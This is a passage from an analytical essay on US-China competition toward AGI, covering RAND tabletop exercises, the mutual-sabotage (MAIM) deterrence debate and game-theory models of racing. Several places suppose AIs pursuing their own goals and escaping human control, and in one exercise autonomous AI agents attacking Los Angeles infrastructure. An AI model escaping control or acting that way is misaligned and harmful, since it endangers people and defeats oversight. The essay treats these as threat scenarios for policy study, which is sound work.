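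Their other historical examples fit less well. They cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iranian nuclear facilities, as evidence that states will take serious risks to stop an adversary from gaining a powerful technology. But the attacker was the stronger side in both cases, if Stuxnet is correctly attributed to the United States and Israel, as it usually is. The examples are therefore better evidence that a leading country would attack a follower than the reverse.

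American export controls appear in both futures. In The New '90s they may be the reason China can't catch up, and in Mushroom Cloud Computing they are one of China's reasons to fight. Which future occurs depends on whether China's leaders think they can accept second place and whether they expect force to work. The size of the American lead does not determine it.

In the Cold War 2 scenario, the United States and China each build AGI as fast as they can and try to keep research and resources from each other, but they end up with roughly equal systems. AGI remains so expensive that other countries can't compete, and the two leaders try to tie those countries to their own technology. Pavel and colleagues count this outcome as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. The rivalry leaves little room for official cooperation on safety,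 so they suggest unofficial talks between experts. They do not explain how China gets round the American restrictions, although the scenario depends on it.

Authoritarian Advantage reverses the positions, so the United States has to respond to China's lead. China leads mainly by spreading the use of AGI across its economy and society, and it gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared compute. The United States, distracted by unemployment, disinformation and unrest at home, turns to protectionism and brings manufacturing back from abroad. These measures weaken it by raising costs, slowing growth and straining its alliances.

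This future depends on AGI fixing an old problem in dictatorships, where subordinates hide bad news from the leader. Pavel and colleagues suppose that an AGI adviser would be loyal and truthful, but in *The AGI Coup* they suppose that AGIs pursue their own goals and escape human control. If AGIs behaved that way, a government that relied on their advice would be especially vulnerable, and China's advantage could become a weakness.

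The Corked Bottle explores bargaining. After a serious AI accident, the United States, China and others sign a treaty that restricts development and allows monitoring of data centres. The United States and China then secretly break it, because monitoring is patchy and each suspects the other. *AI 2040* has a similar starting point but relies on much stronger checks, so the two scenarios differ mostly on whether governments could make verification work.

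### Two Moonshots

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, published by Predd and colleagues in October 2025, asks participants to choose a response to a Chinese plan to spend US$200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. The deadline is more surprising than the sum, which is only two and a half times what Pavel and colleagues say Microsoft alone expected to spend in one financial year. In the second turn, a leading American company reports that it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

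In each exercise, ten to 16 players play the Principals Committee for two hours, with no preparation. An expert briefs them at the start of each turn, and a facilitator leads them through the courses of action that their fictional staffs propose. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

RAND invites policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry to the series. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour run. At that rate, roughly 80 people played Two Moonshots. RAND has since expanded the series to hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

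Players spent much of the discussion on how to help American developers. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they considered giving AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Some wanted to counter China's progress directly, while others wanted an entente, an understanding between rivals short of an alliance.

### Why players with the same facts disagreed

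Players' advice depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage more seriously considered measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China or speed up American development. Those who stressed safety leaned towards an entente.

Players' estimates of the time available also mattered, and these depended on how they defined AGI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) note in a companion report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, that some people define AGI as an AI that performs every intellectual task at least as well as a person, while others focus on its ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. A player using the first definition might expect China to need years to turn AGI into economic and military power, giving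 Washington time to respond. A player using the second might think a lead of a few weeks could be decisive.

These beliefs can pull one person in opposite directions. Suppose a player thinks racing would cut the chance of losing to China from 50 to 30 per cent but add a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. Racing then lowers one risk by 20 percentage points and raises the other by 5, so it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be less than four times as bad as losing. Two players could agree on every probability and still give opposite advice if one thinks AI killing most people would be far worse than Chinese dominance and the other thinks the two are comparable.

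Predd and colleagues found that players' beliefs and recommendations were associated, but this does not show which came first. Someone who already distrusts Beijing may easily believe that a Chinese lead would be permanent. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that other countries can copy AGI within months and the other half that they can't. If both halves gave the same mix of advice, players' general attitudes to China would probably matter more than their views about first-mover advantage.

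### Whom should the government believe?

The players had to judge technical claims that China could reach AGI in twelve months and that the American company had already done so. The company had a reason to exaggerate because it was asking for help, and it made its claim to officials who had just heard about a Chinese programme. Players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly and to have an agreed way of working with AI companies.

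Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, which covers exercises with senior German, Dutch and French officials. These crises did not involve a rival's AGI programme, but the governments still depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Shamir and colleagues recommend using public funding and government purchasing as leverage to get more information. The government would have had such leverage in Two Moonshots, where the company wanted something from it.

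If Washington gave one developer money, electricity and classified data, Chinese officials could also reasonably conclude that the US government was beginning to drive the concentration of American AI, which had until then come from the market. The exercise ends before the players find out how China responds to their advice.

### Attacks by a rival's AI

Cyber Surprise, another scenario Girven lists in the series, gives China a sudden AI advantage in cyber operations that it can use immediately. In Two Moonshots, by contrast, players can argue about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

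In written testimony to the US Senate, Jim Mitre of RAND asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones (Washington Times, 2025). He warned that such a model could upset the balance between cyber attack and defence. It is less clear whether the country that had it would keep its advantage. The other side might repair its systems or build a similar model within months. In that case, the most dangerous period would be short, and the leader would have a reason to act during it.

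It can also be hard to identify who launched a cyberattack. Smith and colleagues studied this problem in Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. In the scenario, an attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and no one knows who is responsible. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should then move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

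The United States could not easily prepare for war with China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so misidentifying the attacker could have very serious consequences. Uncertainty about further attacks made players favour more aggressive responses. They also looked for steps that would help whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. In the second turn, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack.

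### Rivals that can respond

RAND writes the Chinese side of these crises in advance, while other exercises let the rival respond to the players' moves. *Red Kraken* describes one that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in July 2026. Members of two US House committees played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played China's. The agent can respond to moves its designers did not foresee. But doctrine describes what a government and its armed forces plan to do, and leaders may set it aside in a crisis.

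In Intelligence Rising, an older game, people play both sides. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) presented an early version after two years of development and more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game now typically has four teams, which represent governments such as those of China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. It takes four to five hours. Because the teams have different goals, a government may come into conflict with its own country's companies as well as with its rival.

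Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on 43 games over four years. They found that races between the teams were destabilising, that companies' interests were hard to align with national ones, and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, though international agreements in the games were fragile. These results are closer to a forecast of how rivals interact than anything in *Two Moonshots*, because teams that raced faced opponents who could also race.

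The 43 games are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In the journal version of the study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their findings on the views of three senior facilitators, collected through a structured process, whereas RAND's notetakers record each discussion as it happens. Facilitators may remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The games also spanned four years, long enough for players' ideas about AI to change a great deal, so they were not repetitions of the same experiment.

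### What the exercises can prove

Six runs are too few to estimate how often a group of American advisers would choose a particular response. Even if all six groups had given the same advice, the true share of such groups that would give it could plausibly be as low as about 60 per cent, because at that rate six groups would all agree about one time in twenty. The 80 or so players cannot be counted as 80 independent opinions, because people in a group influence one another. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible for generating ideas but makes the runs harder to compare.

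The choice of players may matter more than their number. Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former government principals or staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of 12 included nine junior analysts and only one person with government experience, while everyone in another group was a current or former government employee. RAND found many of the officials through their work on AI or through its own AI policy experts' recommendations. If Two Moonshots drew on a similar pool, its players had probably thought more about AGI than a typical cabinet secretary has. That could distort the results considerably, since the players' advice depended on their beliefs about AGI.

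The players were also free to ignore the interests of the posts they held. RAND asks for only light role-play, and players do not have to copy any real official. A real Treasury secretary might oppose a programme because of its cost, and a real defence secretary might want to protect the military's own projects. Without such pressures, players' advice probably depends more on their personal views than it would if they held office.

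Players in Two Moonshots face no consequences for their mistakes. Some of their advice required bypassing the government's normal procedures, which is easy in a two-hour game with no lawsuits, angry Congress or frightened stock market. The Chinese side doesn't retaliate either. These conditions might make players bolder than real officials, although the absence of domestic political risk could also make it easier to recommend an entente with Beijing. The exercises therefore don't clearly show whether a real committee would be more or less aggressive than the players.

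Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", and the results are more useful for preparedness. The problem of checking a developer's claims came up in both the American and the European exercises, so governments have good reason to work on it now. The results are also evidence against assuming that American advisers would automatically race after hearing about a Chinese AGI programme, since some of RAND's players preferred an understanding with Beijing.

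American players can't reveal what Chinese leaders believe about AGI. To test how Beijing would respond to a huge American project, organisers would brief Chinese researchers and former officials on one and let them deliberate in their own language. Even then, the participants might be reluctant to speak openly if they expected the Party to learn what they recommended.

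## Superintelligence Strategy: the rival threatens sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how governments might threaten sabotage to stop one another's AGI programmes before they succeed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared in March 2025. They call the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

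### The case for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the only state with superintelligence could develop weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even find a way to escape nuclear retaliation. The state could also lose control of the AI, which would endanger every other country. A rival therefore has reason to stop a state's superintelligence project whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong.

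The rival could also learn about the project and disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A developer could protect itself, but doing so would slow its research and make it lose ground in the race.

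If these claims hold, a government that tries to build superintelligence alone should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds. Its rivals face the same threat, so every government holds back.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities, which could threaten targets unrelated to AI. The lower steps give a government a chance to back down. They want rivals to keep the standoff stable by telling each other which projects they would not tolerate, building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and eventually accepting inspections.

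Early responses often confused the claim that governments will behave like this with the claim that they should. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, treats the two separately. Only the first claim is a forecast of how a government would respond to a rival's build-up.

### Why a state might attack early

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks a project because of what it might become. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such an attack with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Political scientists call it preventive, because the attacker expects to be in a worse position later. A pre-emptive attack, in the stricter sense, is made when the enemy is about to attack.

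War kills people and destroys wealth that the two sides could have divided, so it is not obvious why a state would fight rather than bargain. James Fearon gave an influential answer in 1995, which Robert Powell developed in 2006. A state that is growing stronger could promise to stay generous, but nothing forces it to keep that promise once it is strong. The weakening state knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

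Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each period, and the winner of a war would keep all of it from then on. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5, but lasting damage from the war would take away 0.1 a period, so fighting is worth 0.4 a period on average. If it waits, the rising state can let it have everything this period but will then be strong enough to leave it only 0.2 in each later period. Over *n* periods, war is worth 0.4*n* and waiting is worth 1 + 0.2(*n* − 1).

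| Periods at stake | Value of war now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

War is the better choice only if the outcome affects more than four periods. A government would accept the offer if it cares mainly about the next few years, and fight if it is thinking about its survival over decades.

Both states would do better if the rising state could make a promise that the declining state could rely on. If the declining state were guaranteed a third of the prize in each of the last nine of ten periods, waiting would be worth 4.0 to it, as much as war. The rising state would get 6.0, compared with at most 5.0 from war. But when the later periods arrive, the rising state will have no reason to hand over more than 0.2.

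Such a promise would be especially hard to make about superintelligence, because the usual forms of international pressure might not work on a state that had it. Delaney suggests that the United States could build a rule into its AI models against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that it would accept such a strict limit.

Sabotage can be attractive even if its gains are temporary. In the example, an attack that delayed the rival's rise by one period would give the declining state 1 for that period instead of 0.2, a gain of 0.8. The attack would be worthwhile if the state's expected losses from it, including those from a possible war, were less than 0.8. The state would face the same choice again in the next period.

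### How much would a nuclear power lose?

Fearon doubts that AGI would leave a country such as China with so little. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published in September 2025. He argues that a state with AGI could safely invade a nuclear power only if it could destroy all of its nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a near-perfect defence against them. Either would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, without a realistic test. The other side could meanwhile add decoys or find new ways to deliver its weapons.

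North Korea's economy is tiny beside that of the United States and its forces are far smaller, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to protect weak states in the same way against a country that AGI has made much richer. He worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and he thinks the United States and China might cooperate against that danger.

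Fearon's argument implies that the declining state in the example could count on more than 0.2 in each later period. At 0.3, war would be worthwhile only if more than seven periods were at stake, and at 0.4 it would never be worthwhile. Either value would weaken the first step of the case for MAIM. But his argument is strongest when the threat is invasion. A government could keep all its territory and still lose most of its influence abroad, and some governments might think that loss worth fighting over.

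Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter, thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its real effects. Chinese leaders might attack if they wrongly believed that an American AGI could disarm them. But Mueller suggests they might also have no interest in attacking, because they could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what they need, and rely on China being better at using it. Sabotage would only hinder that plan.

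In their April 2025 critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would recognise the danger confidently enough to act. China might stay close behind the United States, or steal the American models. Training AI is also a normal commercial activity, while a missile attack on a data centre would shock most people.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI does the research, and that spy agencies and cyber commands need little encouragement to prepare attacks on a rival's technology. They expect Chinese analysts to understand the stakes as well as American ones do. That is a good reason to expect preparations, but political leaders would have to order a serious attack, and they have more to lose and may be harder to convince.

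### Seeing the project in time

Even a determined government can stop a project only if it finds out early enough. Barnett and Scher define breakout time as the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI capability. The threat works only if rivals can detect the project and respond in less time than that.

Suppose a secret project would take six months to pass the limit. If the rival needs three months to notice, one to decide and one to act, it has a month to spare. If better training methods cut the project's time to four months, the same response comes a month too late. Deciding faster would help, but the rival would then check the evidence less carefully.

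AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two mistakes a government could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack unnecessarily. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a new training method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials by releasing a strong model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. China's planned shared clusters could lead to the first mistake, because from outside they would look much like clusters built for a single project.

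Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but argue that it makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections, months or years pass between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

Their first point depends on what governments would do if nobody promoted MAIM. If they would attack a threatening project anyway, rules and warnings should make mistakes less likely. If they would otherwise tolerate it, a doctrine of attacking such projects could turn a false alarm into a war.

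Barnett and Scher suggest giving governments more time. Countries could let rivals monitor their AI activity, much as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights over members' territory. They could also dismantle some data centres, as the naval powers destroyed some of their warships under a 1922 treaty. But if an existing AI could automate AI research, breakout might be quick even with little compute. Countries might then have to delete such systems and return to weaker ones, which would be hard to verify.

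### Where to draw the line

Even a rival that sees everything must decide what justifies an attack. Hendrycks proposes that governments should not let one another fully automate AI research, with thousands of AIs designing the next generation. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this is about the last point at which a government could react. AI also takes over research gradually, so a developer could automate a little more each month without ever giving its rival a clear moment to act, a tactic known as salami slicing.

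Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without stating exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no one has taken down the American power grid. Governments could also clarify their limits through regular talks, and a small act of sabotage could serve as a warning.

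The analogy has a weakness. Anyone planning to black out a country knows that the act is hostile, but a company training a slightly better model than last year's may not realise that its work looks threatening to a foreign government until the first attack.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating compute in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. A rival's concentration of compute could then be an offence in itself, rather than evidence that it might commit one later. This would solve much of the monitoring problem, but governments would have to forbid or restrict data centres that also run ordinary commercial services, and China and the United States are both trying to build more of them.

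Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept the inspections that MAIM eventually relies on. Abecassis finds this circular, since a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something that it needs inspectors to detect. To get inspectors in, it would first have to threaten something else that its rival values, which makes the demand look more like blackmail.

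### Would the threat work?

An attack on an AI project may only slow it down. MIRI's Abecassis notes that developers can restart training from a saved copy and turn off equipment before the damage spreads. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges vulnerable to it. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both continued, but more slowly. The first American cyberattacks in the scenario *AI 2027* fail in a similar way.

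A delay can be valuable enough to make an attack worthwhile, as the earlier example showed, but expecting one gives the target little reason to stop. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three RAND researchers whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that a state that gives up its project to avoid an attack loses what the attack would have destroyed. The likely result is repeated sabotage, as in Root's simplest formal game, and continued development on both sides, not mutual restraint.

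Hendrycks and Khoja think the threats would still be useful. The threats could push developers away from the riskiest methods and force a determined state to spend money on protection instead of research. If the state protected its project heavily and refused to talk, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could also hide or disperse their work, by using protected underground sites or training a model across many smaller data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that this is expensive now, but a dangerous project may need fewer resources as chips and algorithms improve. *Against racing to AGI* gives this as one reason to expect such a standoff to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that it will last for some years, until governments can verify an agreement.

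The greatest risk is that an attack on a data centre starts a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might consider the prospect of nuclear retaliation worse than the chance of American dominance. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter them, because, as Mueller notes, a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy more valuable American ones.

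The lower steps of the ladder are much easier to take. Mueller points out that if an attack costs very little, a state may try it even when it will probably fail. An attacker may also hope to go unidentified, which weakens the threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the fear of losing a project can deter a developer, whoever causes the loss. This is true of the developer, but a government that doesn't know who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong country.

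Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of the whole sequence.

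These are one analyst's judgements, and the total depends heavily on what Beijing believes. If the first probability were 40 per cent, the total would fall to about 14 per cent. Delaney notes that the later steps also affect the earlier ones, because China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. But his estimate shows that a critic of MAIM can still take it seriously. The estimate also covers only the case in which the United States gives way. The overall chance that China attacks an American build-up would be higher, because it includes sabotage that fails or leads to a wider conflict.

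### Racing faster or becoming harder to hurt

Sarah Kreps proposes a different way to avoid such a conflict in her chapter of the RAND and Perry World House volume. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were unsure of each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period, provided governments could see one another's test results and the scale of their training runs. AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react to a sanction or a blockade.

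Kreps concedes that China might prefer secrecy, and that governments might trust faulty AI forecasts too much. In the next chapter, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed itself is the problem, because competition pushes developers to cut corners. By 2025, companies were giving outside testers days or weeks to examine new models, though two years earlier they had sometimes delayed a release for months.

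Preventive war raises another problem for Kreps's argument, because it can be worthwhile even when both states know every number, as in the earlier example. Better information prevents wars that start from a misunderstanding, but it does not make a promise binding. A faster decline also gives the declining state more reason to fight. If its share fell gradually from 1 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and then 0.2, instead of dropping to 0.2 at once, war would be worthwhile only if more than ten periods were at stake, rather than four. A quick and fully visible race could therefore be more dangerous than a slow one if leaders expect the loser to lose nearly everything.

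Mueller divides the ways of discouraging an attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation and making peace more attractive. These can conflict. If the United States protects its data centres thoroughly, it can't also reassure China by leaving them vulnerable, as MAIM requires. Mueller therefore prefers measures that support one approach without weakening another, such as better ways to trace attacks and spare capacity at several sites. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI will bring. The American government has limited influence over this, because companies have a financial interest in making large claims.

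Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the emphasis on protection into a full alternative in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race develops, rather than to win or slow it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another response to MAIM, similarly relies on restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

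Rideout and MAIM differ on whether an AI industry should be easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavy protection could look like a drastic escalation, while Mueller thinks that most resilience measures threaten nobody. The two positions are not completely opposed, because visible spare data centres are less alarming than a secret bunker. But if Chinese leaders believed they would need the option of sabotage, any measure that made American AI harder to stop might lead them to act before the protection was ready.

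Rideout is therefore safer if China's leaders share Fearon's confidence in nuclear weapons. It also depends on the cooperation of the private companies that own most of the data centres, and Mueller expects them to resist paying for resilience unless someone convinces them they need it.

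## Game-theory models of the race between two states

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the fear of sabotage to restrain both countries. Rivals might also hold back without any threat if each expected to lose more than it gained by racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that would happen, given what each side wants and can do.

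### The prisoner's dilemma

Models of the AGI race usually start from the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Suppose each serves one year if both stay silent and three if both talk. If only one talks, he goes free and the other serves five years.

Talking gives a suspect a shorter sentence whatever the other does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. Both suspects therefore talk and serve three years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent. This result is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither suspect can do better by changing only his own choice.

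### Two identical countries

Abraham and colleagues describe a race with the same structure. Two identical countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

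A country whose rival keeps to the baseline can raise its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x by accelerating. Being first is worth A − B more than being second. Both countries accelerate if the expected gain is larger than the cost:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table shows what each country can expect if c is 5, and what changes if c rises to 15.

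| Choices | Payoffs if c = 5 | Payoffs if c = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one accelerates | 77 for that country, 53 for the other | 67 for that country, 43 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 55 each |

When c is 5, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. It gives a country 77 instead of 70 if the rival does not accelerate, and 65 instead of 53 if the rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate, and each gets 65 instead of 70. They face more danger and gain nothing, because each still has a 50 per cent chance of being first.

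Mutual restraint becomes stable once c passes 12. When c is 15, a country whose rival keeps to the baseline does better by keeping to it too. Restraint would also become possible with c still at 5 if B rose above 75, for example because the leader promised to share the benefits, or if x rose above about 0.42 because haste brought only a small advantage.

Even then, the two countries may not cooperate. If one accelerates, the other bears c whether or not it accelerates too, so it compares only 55 with 43 and accelerates. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game because restraint and racing are both equilibria, and each country has to guess which one the other expects.

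In this example, a country does better to hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is more than 12 divided by c. That threshold is 80 per cent when c is 15 and 20 per cent when c is 60, so a country needs less confidence in its rival when the danger is greater. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large c becomes.

### What repetition adds

Governments can change course from year to year, so a country that races today may face retaliation later. This threat can sustain cooperation if neither side knows which round will be the last and both care enough about the future. If both know which round is the last, they both accelerate in it because no one can retaliate afterward. Since that outcome is settled in advance, neither side has a reason for restraint in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

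In the version by Abraham and colleagues, the game ends when AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries receive an interim return on their investment. Suppose this return is 4 each if both countries keep to the baseline and 2 each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 5 and its rival gets 1. When AGI arrives, the payoffs are those in the first column of the table, where c is 5 and the one-shot game ends in a race.

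If each country has to choose one pace permanently, accelerating is still better, because it brings a higher interim return and a better chance of being first. But the countries may be able to adopt a grim trigger strategy, in which both start at the baseline pace and both accelerate permanently if either one does. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, permanent restraint is worth 106 to each country and accelerating first is worth about 87, so the threat of retaliation deters both from accelerating.

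If each round has a 50 per cent chance of being the last, restraint is worth 74 and breaking ranks 74.5. Too few rounds are likely to remain for the punishment to be a deterrent. Two countries could therefore cooperate for years and then race once AGI seemed close, even if their relationship and the danger had not changed.

For this to work, mutual restraint must also yield higher returns in the meantime than mutual racing. That is not obvious for AI, since developers earn money by releasing better models quickly. Abraham and colleagues do not specify the interim returns, so their model does not show whether this condition holds.

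In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety measures improve at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety measures, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

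Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced and by 5 per cent if they kept pace with safety. Both would then be better off keeping pace with safety if racing carried a constant risk of disaster of more than about 5 per cent a year. Whether they would do so depends on how high the risk is. If it is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, and at high levels racing is no longer stable.

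In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the more capable firm. The leader can therefore reduce it by pausing until safety or its rival catches up, even while the follower keeps racing. This makes restraint easier than in the RAND report, where a country gains no safety by holding back alone. But restraint becomes harder if firms can conceal their newest models for a time, because a firm could then build a larger lead before its rival responded.

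### Sabotage and "wonder weapons"

The simplest game in Root's RAND paper is also a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In it, the United States and China each choose to sabotage the other's economy or AI programme, for the same reason that the two suspects betray each other.

Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons" that could come from AGI breakthroughs, followed by repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes competition and instability worse. His result for repeated play seems to contradict that of Abraham and colleagues, who find that repetition can support cooperation.

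A simple example shows how both could be right. Suppose cooperation gives each country 3 a year and mutual sabotage gives each 1. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. If sabotage leads to permanent retaliation, cooperation is stable as long as each government values next year's payoffs at least a third as much as this year's. If sabotage also protects a breakthrough weapon, so that the saboteur gets 10 instead of 4, that threshold rises to 78 per cent. If the weapon also left the victim unable to retaliate, cooperation would be unstable however much governments valued future payoffs.

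Repeated play helps only while the victim can still retaliate. Root introduces wonder weapons before he adds repeated play, which may explain his more pessimistic result. Pre-emptive strikes make matters worse because a government that expects an attack has a reason to move first, much as a declining state may choose to fight before it weakens further.

In Root's final version, the shared risks that make cooperation possible build up over time and could give both governments a reason to keep the technology from spreading. In both RAND papers, the countries compete when they consider only their gains from getting ahead, and restraint depends heavily on what both could lose.

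### Does more danger make racing less likely?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that greater danger may not deter racing at all. In the model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. A player who waits does not avoid the danger, because the other may deploy first. The cost of a catastrophe therefore counts equally against deploying and waiting, and cancels out, as c does in the RAND model once a rival has accelerated.

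The result is what Tan calls a "suicide region", in which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. Greater harm from a catastrophe enlarges this region because it makes more deployments losing ones without weakening the incentive to go first.

In contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that both countries pause if the cost is high enough. The difference comes mainly from how the paper models risk, which depends only on the winner's safety. A country that pauses might still win, and would then do so safely, so pausing reduces the danger even if its rival races.

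Each country chooses whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while one that wins after pausing has none. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. If C is 3, the loss from a catastrophe is three times the gain from a safe win, both measured against a safe defeat.

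The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' appendix also cover races in which one country starts ahead. The next table applies them to a winner-takes-all race in which the stronger country usually wins. In the second row, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice.

| Starting position | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
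|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| One country well ahead | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

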